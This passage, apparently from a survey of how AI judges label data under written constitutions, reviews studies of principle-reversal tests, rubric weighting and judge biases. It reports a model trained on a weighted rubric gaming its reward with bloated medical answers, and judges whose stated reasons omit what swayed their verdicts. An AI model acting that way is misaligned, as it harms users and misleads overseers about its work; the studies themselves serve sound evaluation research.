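Removing the principle gives the most ambiguous result. If the labels stay the same, the judge may not have been using the principle, or it may apply the same standard without it, as a model with safety training probably does for cruelty. Reversing the principle separates these cases better because the text then conflicts with the judge's existing standard. Reversal can mislead when the new principle is repugnant, since a judge might not reward the crueller response but still follow a principle about tone.

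### A judge that always picks the longer response

Suppose a principle favours the response that explains its reasoning more fully, and a developer has reference labels for 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the fuller explanation is also the longer response. A judge that always picks the longer response would then agree with 80% of the reference labels, and so would a judge that applies the principle but makes mistakes on 20 pairs. If the better response comes first in half of the pairs, both also have a kappa of about 0.6, so correcting for chance agreement doesn't distinguish the two judges.

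The developer now reverses the principle to favour the response that explains its reasoning less fully, which reverses every correct label.

| | Always picks the longer response | Applies the principle, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under the original principle | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement under the reversed principle | 20% | 80% |
| Verdicts that flip | 0% | 68% |

The first judge keeps all 100 verdicts, which shows that its labels don't depend on the text. The second flips its verdict when it is right under both principles or wrong under both. If its mistakes under the two principles are independent, that happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, so even a good judge won't flip every verdict.

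For comparisons, this test needs no human labels, because the developer only has to count the flips. It doesn't identify length as the cause, but the developer could check for that by padding the shorter response in each pair with filler until it is the longer one. The first judge would then change every verdict.

### Changing the rules for real judges

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with pass-or-fail criteria written by clinicians. They had a model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite and left the responses unchanged. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of responses written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. In a separate test, they kept the criterion and replaced a response that met it with one that didn't. The verdict changed in 37.7%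 of 493 pairs.

These results are poor, but they probably exaggerate the problem. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Pass-or-fail criteria are also harder to reverse than preferences. A response that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose", so a careful judge would correctly give the same verdict on both.

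Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the responses, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would make even perfect labels partly predictable from the criteria.

Newer judges do respond to the text. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. For instance, the strict policy counted any violation, while the lenient one counted only "clear and significant violations". The change altered between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 515 of the 516 altered verdicts went from unsafe to safe. Half of the sampled cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the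 collection they came from, so ordinary cases would probably produce fewer changes.

The researchers also reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. Judge models sometimes change their verdicts when run again on identical text, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happened. Rewording still changed up to about 10% of verdicts for the four smaller models. Just moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model, rewording changed no more verdicts than running the identical text again did.

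The real change had a much larger effect than the meaningless changes on every model, so the figures from Weng and colleagues don't support their conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. But a judge could pass the strict-to-lenient test by noticing how severe the wording is, without working out which actions the policy covers.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) also finds that the text matters, since a checklist's content affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model did. It cites other research in which edits to a rubric passed the usual validation but shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%. A developer who edits a constitution for clarity may therefore change the labels without meaning to.

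### Giving the judge the wrong definition

A harder test keeps the task the same but supplies a related definition with different boundaries. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), an article by three Caltech researchers, gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this" in an online game. A gaming company may count this as toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

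*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models labelled 1,000 posts or comments from each of five collections, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. The researchers gave the models no definition, the collection's own, or one from elsewhere, and asked for a confidence score with each label.

| Definition supplied | Accuracy | Average confidence |
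|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| The collection's own | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Toxicity in gaming | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models did respond to the definitions. They flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too little with the two narrow hate speech definitions and about 13 points too much with the broad gaming definition. Their confidence hardly changed and was highest with one of the wrong definitions, so a developer who had pasted in the wrong document would have had no warning.

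Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they also say that the models did not necessarily detect that the definition was wrong. A judge that faithfully applies whatever text it receives should be just as confident with the wrong text as with the right one. Its confidence, like the soft labels of 2022, can at best show how borderline a case is under that text.

Accuracy also gives little warning that a model isn't relying on the written definition. Removing the definition lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, which suggests that the models relied mostly on a concept of toxicity they already had. When a model mislabelled a post without a definition, adding definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts corrected the label only 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% of the time when the model was more than 90% confident. Some of these "mistakes" were probably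 errors in the human labels, which no prompt could fix, and all nine models are now old. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a clearer principle will change labels a model is already confident about.

The models that followed definitions most readily also followed bad ones. With the Twitter definition, Mistral Small corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors but got 21.0% of its previously correct labels wrong. When labels depend heavily on the text, the developer's drafting mistakes cause more labelling errors.

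The researchers suggest a quick check before labelling starts. The developer asks each candidate model to explain the concept in its own words, then measures how closely the explanation matches the written definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the collections. The check helps the developer choose a model for labelling, but that model may agree with the current text and still not change its labels when the text is revised.

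### Reference labels that surface features predict

A judge that ignores the principle can also score well because the reference labels are easy to guess. Chen and colleagues examined five public collections used to test judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. These predictors are construct-blind, meaning that they have no access to the property the labels are meant to measure.

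In the four collections that contain pairs of responses, the predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. The match rate was highest for the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, and lowest for RM-Bench, whose developers deliberately varied the style of the responses in every pair. The fifth collection has ratings of single responses, so this measure doesn't apply to it.

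Controlling for one feature can create a new shortcut. RewardBench tried to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones. As a result, always picking the shorter response is now right 59.7% of the time.

These results don't prove that language models use the same shortcuts, and most judges score well above 67%. They do mean that a judge's agreement should be compared with a construct-blind program's score rather than with guessing. It is also unclear why surface features predict people's votes so well. Length and formatting may sway people, or better answers may tend to be longer and tidier.

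The problem was far worse in another dataset, where each response was labelled by how it was generated: the predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs. Samples written to fit a category from a constitution are labelled the same way and carry the same risk.

The edits to scientific claims described earlier avoid this weakness, because each pair differs in only one respect. Chen and colleagues also used separate families of models to write, check and judge the edits, so no model assessed its own work. At settings where judges rarely reacted to irrelevant edits, they caught 38.3% of the edits that made a claim cover more situations, but only 26.2% of those that made it sound more certain. All seven judges were worse at catching the second kind. If a constitution forbade both in one sentence about overclaiming, the labels would follow the rule more faithfully for claims that cover too much than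 for claims that sound too certain.

The judges also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the relevant edits and Llama 4 Scout only 9%. Llama was slightly more stable when an edit was irrelevant, so a developer who chose between them on stability alone would have picked Llama despite its much lower detection rate.

### Position, length and the judge's own answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position and length effects in 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored position would have picked the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of this. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19, so Qwen picked the response in one position about 69% of the time. Qwen still gave the same verdict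 on more than 95% of repeated runs.

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to correct. Google did so for its AI feedback by labelling each pair in both orders and averaging the results. This doubles the labelling work, and some pairs will end up as ties.

Length appeared to have almost no effect. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, whereas studies from 2023 had found large effects. Such a low correlation is surprising because the pairs came from MT-Bench, where surface features predict two-thirds of the human votes, and the judges matched 79% to 85% of those votes. Most of the predictive power may come from features other than length, or the measure may miss part of the effect. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions for comparing responses, and they don't claim the result holds for others.

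Judges still have a clear preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

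self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own. The preference persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria. Revealing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 places, so brand loyalty is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps a model ranks its own answers higher because it judges them with the same medical opinions and blind spots it had when writing them.

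Judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with requirements that a program can check. When an answer failed a requirement, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was its own. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

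In the comparison phase of Constitutional AI, both responses came from the same model, so a general preference for that model's writing couldn't favour either one. Such a preference is a bigger concern when a model judges whether its own drafts comply with a constitution, or when a developer builds training data by comparing answers from several models.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

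A judge's citing a principle to explain its verdict does not prove that the principle caused the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations by attaching irrelevant notes to pairs of responses, then swapping the notes. For example, one response might carry a note that it was from 1950 and the other that it was from 2025.

Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points toward whichever response seemed newer, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices there still shifted by 32 points.

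A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since old information may be out of date. It is hardly relevant to fiction, where some of the shifts were just as large. The six judges are all old models, and newer ones may be less affected by the date. The test still suits a constitution-based judge, because the researchers know what caused the change and can check whether the judge's explanation includes it.

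In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) applied the same idea to summaries. Judges compared a language model's summary with one from an older program under several conditions, including no labels, correct labels, swapped labels and a meaningless badge. The labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. The researchers could also measure how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. Such a change would show that the judge was fitting its reasons to the label.

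They reduced these effects by making the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before scoring. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards, and it scores the summaries from the notes alone. With a constitution, the judge would quote the parts of a response that bear on each principle before giving a verdict. This makes it harder to invent reasons for a verdict after giving it, though a judge that already favours one response can still choose its quotations selectively.

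Other researchers train judges to give better reasons. Wang and colleagues multiply a judge's reward for its verdict by a score for how well its reasons match those people gave, so a correct verdict with entirely wrong reasons receives no reward. *Judging the Justification* (2026) needs no human reasons because it checks whether the judge's own reasons are valid and support its verdict. It then trains the judge to prefer the better-supported of several correct judgements.

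Both methods should make explanations more useful to a human reader. But a judge could learn to write a more convincing argument for a verdict it reached in some other way. To check for this, a developer could remove from the response the feature that the judge cites and see whether the verdict changes.

### Training a judge to follow any principle

Most reward models, including the preference model in Constitutional AI, learn one fixed standard from their training labels. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that receives a principle along with the responses it scores. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, then trained on 150 and held out 50 for testing.

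For each test principle and prompt, ten language models wrote responses meant to follow the principle. Four large models then scored and ranked the responses, and a program kept the rankings that most of these four models supported. Two people checked each result, and the researchers discarded any that either person rejected. They made about 4,000 training examples in a similar way but without the human check.

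The judge, an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was trained with reinforcement learning to reproduce these rankings. Its reward depended on the size of each mistake. If three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

| Judge | Accuracy on the 50 new principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
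| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The training improved accuracy by 10.6 percentage points and brought a small model almost level with GPT-4.1. Training the model to imitate the correct rankings directly, by contrast, lowered its accuracy to 62.3%, below where it had started.

In the removal test in the second row of the table, a model that never received a principle still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly. This is probably because all ten writers were trying to follow the same principle, so the more capable ones tended to write the better response whatever the principle was. Providing the principle raised the score by about 14.5 points. The reference rankings are also partly circular, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced them.

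A second result is more encouraging. It shows that, with suitable training, a written principle can largely override a judge's preference for polished answers. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the wrong answer is more detailed and better formatted than the right one. Yu and colleagues instructed their specially trained judge to put correctness ahead of style and length, and it chose the right answer 84.4% of the time. The same model without that training scored 74.4%, and one leading conventional reward model scored 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.

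Tests of whether a judge follows the stated principle still need work. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which has 487 samples and avoids the circularity by using only labels on which three people agreed. But its seven principles all concern ordinary faults, such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing, so a judge could do well by preferring good writing in general. A harder test would give the judge the same pair of responses under two opposed principles, such as one favouring brevity and one favouring detail, because no fixed preference can satisfy both.

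## How several principles become one label

The label can be undecided even when every principle is clear and the judge applies each one correctly. One principle may favour response A and another response B, and most lists of principles include no rule for resolving the conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, call the missing part the executor, meaning whatever turns the verdicts on single principles into one final label. It can be a judge that reads the whole list, a majority vote or a fixed order of priority.

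The third premise behind trusting a label is that the labeller combines the principles as the text directs. Constitutional AI avoided this step by drawing one principle for each comparison, but a judge that reads a whole constitution has to combine its principles.

A developer who already has labels can use them to assess a single principle by its coverage and accuracy. For each pair of responses, a model records which response the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. Coverage is the share of pairs where the principle favours a response, and accuracy is the share of those pairs where that choice matches the existing label.

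### Five principles, two labels

Suppose a user asks for a quick explanation of why their bread didn't rise. Response A is short and friendly but wrong about which ingredient caused the problem. Response B is correct but long and a little stiff.

| Prefer the response that... | Coverage | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| is factually correct | 60% | 80% | B |
| is more concise | 90% | 65% | A |
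| has a friendlier tone | 85% | 60% | A |
| includes working code | 5% | 75% | Not applicable |
| declines to help with a crime | 2% | 70% | Not applicable |

A majority vote picks A by two to one, but a priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B. Both methods use the same five verdicts, so applying the principles more carefully wouldn't make them produce the same label.

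Weighting the votes is a compromise between the two. If the principles' errors are independent, the best weight for a principle with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). Factual correctness then gets a weight of 1.39, and conciseness and tone together get 0.62 + 0.41 = 1.03, so B wins. If conciseness and tone had each been 70% accurate, their combined weight would have been 1.69 and A would have won. But a developer writing a new constitution has no existing labels from which to calculate accuracies, so the executor supplies the order or the weights unless the text states them.

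### Recovering principles from labels

One way to find out how much a list of principles explains is to start from labels that already exist. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, search for the short constitution c that best allows a model M to reproduce them:

maximize agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p₀ stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that M gives after reading c. The method has five steps:

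1. Show a language model a labelled pair and ask it for principles that would explain the choice. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group the proposals by similarity of meaning, since many are near-duplicates.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Have a model vote on the labelled pairs under each remaining principle.
5. Discard principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs or do more harm than good, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

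A judge then reads the finished constitution and labels pairs that were not used to write it. If its labels match people's choices more often with the constitution than without it, the text must contain some information about how people chose.

This comparison is uninformative when the judge's choices already match people's preferences. On human labels for 648 response pairs from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed every label and ran the method again. Without a constitution, GPT-4o now matched only 27% of the labels. With a constitution recovered from 65 of the reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on 65 new ones. Given the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing, so the text was useful only to a judge that could follow principles contrary to its default choices.

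Recovered principles can also reveal habits that no developer would write down. In a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, the principle of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the labels it applied to.

A good match doesn't mean that people used the principles. Findeis and colleagues say that they can't show causation and that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both assistants politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A model given only the preference might instead infer a principle about detail.

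Their version of the method derives some principles from such written reasons and others from people's general statements about how AI should behave. It needs the general statements because ordinary comparisons rarely involve the most serious harms. If neither response is dangerous, the label can't show that the annotator cares about danger. People in the study preferred the resulting constitution to one recovered from labels alone, although models trained on the two scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

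### Changing the executor

Findeis and colleagues used a language model to apply the constitution, so the accuracy they measured depends on both the constitution and the model. Clifford and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the principles fixed and changing only what applied them.

The human preferences came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, each recovered principles from all three datasets, making 18 set-ups. Each constitution had 30 principles, chosen so that a majority vote among them would match as many of the training labels as possible.

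The original principles were often narrow or vague, such as preferring the response with "more specific hashtags". The researchers therefore tested a refined method that drops weak candidates early. It also shows a model the pairs on which a middling principle fails and asks for a better wording. These are the averages on new pairs:

| Executor | Matches human label, original principles | Matches human label, refined | Agrees with judge, original | Agrees with judge, refined |
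|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose different responses in more than a quarter of pairs. Because the researchers balanced the order of the responses, chance agreement would be about 50%, so agreement of 73.4% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.47 and 78.4% to roughly 0.57.

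The figures also show how often each executor was right when the two disagreed, because there are only two possible labels and exactly one executor matches the human label in each disagreement. With the original principles, they disagreed on 26.6% of pairs and the judge was 3.8 points more accurate overall. The judge was therefore right in (26.6 + 3.8) / 2 = 15.2% of pairs and the majority vote in 11.4%, so the judge was right in 57% of the disagreements. After refinement, that share fell to 52%, so human preferences gave almost no reason to favour either executor, even though the choice between them still changed more than a fifth of the labels.

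Refinement may have helped partly by leaving the executor fewer conflicts to settle. Many of the refined principles contain their own exceptions. One favours the response that follows numerical limits precisely, "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements", so the executor does not have to decide whether precision or accuracy takes priority.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions rather than from how the principles are combined. In the published instructions, the judge receives the user's request along with the two responses, while the instructions for voting under single principles mention only the two samples. If those samples didn't include the request, the majority vote was based on less information. The voting model was also told to be decisive and to say "not applicable" only when a principle truly couldn't apply, which probably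 added many weak votes. On Chatbot Arena, majority voting got worse once the constitution grew past 20 to 30 principles, because votes from poor principles began to outnumber votes from good ones.

The judges matched near 65% of the human labels whatever the researchers did. It's hard to know how good that is, because people's choices are inconsistent and 100% is out of reach. Clifford and colleagues also don't report how well the judges would do with no constitution, so we can't tell how much of the 65% is due to the principles. Very different constitutions could also reach similar scores. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 recovered principles that emphasized understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini recovered principles that favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. Judges using these lists matched 65.7% and 66.0%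 of the labels, respectively.

### Disagreement about single votes

Models also disagreed about individual principles, before the judgments were combined into one label. When two models both thought that an original principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, or 73% with refined principles. A single model run twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, even with random sampling turned off. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore the same instability that a single model shows between runs, and the rest comes from models reading the principles differently.

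The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for a good part of that remainder. On the original principles, it agreed with the other models about 66% of the time on average, while the other five agreed with each other about 75% of the time. Better judges would probably reduce this problem, but not necessarily the disagreement between executors, because even two perfect readers can combine the same votes in different ways.

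### Why a decision tree is bad at counting votes

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as which response the first principle favours. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with the final label. The tree's appeal as an executor is that anyone can follow the path to a label. In the experiment, however, single trees matched fewer human labels than a plain majority vote, a result for which Clifford and colleagues have a mathematical explanation.

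Take 31 principles that all apply, so that 16 votes win. Before a tree can safely output A, it must have seen at least 16 votes for A. If it had seen only 15, the votes it hadn't checked could all be for B. A leaf that has seen 16 votes leaves at most 15 unchecked, and these can fall in 2¹⁵ ways, so the leaf covers at most 2¹⁵ combinations of votes. But A wins in half of all 2³¹ combinations, which is 2³⁰. The tree therefore needs at least 2³⁰ / 2¹⁵ = 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves for A alone. In general, an exact majority rule over an odd number d of principles needs at least

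2^((d − 1)/2)

leaves. A priority rule needs only 2d + 1, or 63 for 31 principles. It checks the most important principle first, stops if there is a vote and otherwise moves on to the next, with one last leaf for the case where nothing applies.

The result is about trees, and majority voting itself is still easy to understand, since "count the votes" describes it completely. A tree small enough to read can use only a few principles to reach any one label, so it will tend to look like a priority rule. A developer who fits a small tree to a judge's labels to find out how the judge weighs principles could easily conclude that the judge follows a strict ranking when it was adding up many small considerations.

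### From recovered principles to written ones

Clifford and colleagues argue that the same ambiguity affects constitutions written for training, but they tested only recovered ones. Some of their findings apply to training constitutions better than others do.

The 65% match has no equivalent when a developer uses a constitution to create labels, because there are no earlier labels to reproduce. Agreement between executors can still be measured, since that requires no correct answer, but the rate could be quite different for a written constitution. A model guessed the recovered principles from 520 to 800 labelled pairs, and many of those principles concern trivial details. By contrast, people choose the principles in a written constitution deliberately and can explain how they fit together.

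A written constitution can also specify, at least in part, how its principles should be combined into a label. The levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec work as a priority rule, but they don't settle conflicts between rules on the same level. Anthropic's 2026 constitution mostly calls for weighing the considerations together, so applying it faithfully requires a judge. A majority vote would violate the document's instructions even if it produced sensible labels.

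A developer can run this diagnosis before training by labelling the same pairs with two executors and inspecting those where the labels differ. Clifford and colleagues suggest that people use such pairs to revise the principles. Their experiments took about 350,000 model calls and cost an estimated $250.

### Fitting the weights to a policy

A developer can avoid relying on a hidden weighing by writing the formula down. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They broke the company's example safety policy into yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user. A grading model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward for a response c to a prompt p is

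R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_helpful is the score of a preference model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly one of these probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. A few of the φᵢ combine several propositions into a broader class, such as an ideal refusal.

The policy determines how responses should rank. If a request calls for a refusal, a brief and polite one comes first, a preachy one lower and a harmful answer last. The researchers had a model write four responses of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, then chose the weights that best reproduced the ranking. For each pair in which c₁ should beat c₂, they minimized

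loss = max(0, 1 + R(p, c₂) − R(p, c₁))

If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss reaches zero once the better response leads by one point. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

This method comes about as close as any published one to combining principles as a text directs, because the developer can check on new examples whether the formula ranks responses in the order the policy requires. But a rule's weight doesn't show how much the rule matters, because the fit makes the weights as large as necessary to overrule the helpfulness score. A trivial rule could get a large weight if that score tends to oppose it.

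In human evaluations, the model trained this way avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%. OpenAI's main measure combines the two rates, giving 97.1 for the first model and 91.7 for the second, but a developer who cares mainly about unsafe content might still prefer the second. OpenAI also tried setting the weights by hand, at evenly spaced values from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a harmful one. This generally led to more unnecessary refusals, though multiplying the weights by ten made the model about as safe as the one trained on human labels, with far fewer refusals.

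The method suits rules that a grader can check one at a time. Mu and colleagues say it would be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay.

### One preference model per principle

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, kept the principles separate until reinforcement learning. A judge compared pairs of responses under each of 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and Williams used the judge's labels to train a separate preference model for each principle. A formula then combined the 12 models' scores into one reward.

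Williams tried very different formulas, including the weighted sum, minimum, median and product of the scores. All of them beat a single preference model trained with the 2022 method, and the differences between them were no larger than noise. This seems to conflict with the results on executors, but the choice of formula matters less if the principles usually favour the same response, and some of the principles were quite strongly correlated. An average over all prompts can also hide differences on the few where the principles conflict. The models were old and small, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B.

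Using a separate model for each principle makes it much easier to correct an unwanted preference. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, only sycophancy received a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. In a single preference model trained on mixed labels, the same preference for sycophancy would be hard to find and even harder to remove.

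### What goes wrong in a weighted checklist

More recent work combines criteria from a rubric, a checklist that usually applies to one prompt and works like a miniature constitution for it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and mark their importance. In one version, a judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is

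r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a parent describes a baby who is struggling to breathe. The rubric has one essential criterion, telling the parent to call an ambulance, along with three important and two optional ones, so the weights add up to 3.7. A reply that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 / 3.7 = 0.27, while a reply that meets all the others but not that one scores 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73.

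*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes this problem and a related one, in which overlapping criteria credit a response several times for the same thing. Constitutions are prone to both. Many of the 16 principles from 2022 were near-duplicates, and a majority vote would have counted each one separately. Splitting a long document into hundreds of criteria has a similar effect, because a subject gains influence just by having a longer section.

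A sum also treats the criteria as independent, when some make sense only if others hold. For example, explaining why a dose is safe deserves no credit if the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes mapping these dependencies as a graph and adjusting each score accordingly.

Even equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the judge returns a score instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it minus its average score when a response doesn't:

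Δₖ = E[Dₖ | met] − E[Dₖ | not met]

If the judge's scores are decisive on formatting, with a gain of 20, and less so on accuracy, with a gain of 5, formatting counts four times as much in a plain sum. Rescaling the scores to make every gain equal removes this imbalance but can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this, using the correct answers to calculate the gains exactly, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on the criteria that are hardest to judge. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

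### Leaving the weighing to the judge

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This method produced the best results overall. They found that fixed weights offer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle and hard to tune.

The best evidence for a holistic judgement comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which kept the wording of medical rubrics fixed and changed only how a small model's reward combined the criteria. A stronger model then scored the trained models' answers against detailed checklists like those used in training. It also scored them against criteria, never used in training, that doctors had written about whether the answer made the right decision for the patient.

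| Reward during training | Checklist score | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One judgement of the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, the model learned to earn easy points. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. The incentive was visible before training, when naming a relevant item with no analysis raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the answers by 42% or changing the weights hardly helped.

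The holistic judge recovered almost 40% of the loss, but the model trained with it still did much worse on the doctors' criteria than the untrained one. It also did little better than the weighted sum in science, where each criterion can require checking a whole derivation and a long list may overload the judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues against single verdicts more generally. If a judge weighs ten criteria equally, an improvement in one changes the overall comparison only slightly, and differences in the other nine can easily hide it. Mu and colleagues observed that models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones based on a large policy.

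*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that changing the weights or the way the verdicts were added up barely affected accuracy when the criteria and individual verdicts were held fixed. This is compatible with the medical results because the 2026 study scored existing responses, most of which probably don't exploit the formula. Reinforcement learning searches for responses that do, so a flaw that affects few ordinary answers can end up affecting most of the trained model's answers.

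Unlike a fixed formula, a judge can also vary the importance of a principle from case to case. For example, brevity matters much more when someone may need an ambulance than in a history lesson. But nobody can tell from the constitution how the judge weighs the principles. Clifford and colleagues point out that a judge may ignore principles, add criteria of its own and settle conflicts by its own preferences, all of which can improve the labels while making the constitution a worse explanation of them.

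A developer can have the judge record a verdict on each principle before it gives the final label. When the label goes against most of those verdicts, the judge has treated some principle as more important than the others. If the same principle repeatedly outweighs the others, the developer can write that priority into the constitution or correct the judge.

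## What the labels teach the trained model

The fourth premise behind a trusted label is that the model learns the lesson the principle describes. A label can follow from the constitution and still teach the model something else, because several habits could produce the labelled behaviour on the training samples. For example, labels based on the principle about doses of medicine might teach a model to check whatever affects safety, or just to ask everyone's age.

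### Which principles a trained model follows

The most direct test is to train a model and check its behaviour against each principle separately. *C3AI* did this with 58 principles from an early Anthropic constitution. The researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 11,230 conversations, using principles drawn at random from the 58. They trained a second model with only 15 of the principles.

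To choose the 15 principles without human labels, they recorded which response each principle favoured in 300 other conversations and linked principles that tended to favour the same responses. They then dropped near-duplicates and kept principles that had reasonably strong links and consistently fell into the same group.

| Measure | Before this training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
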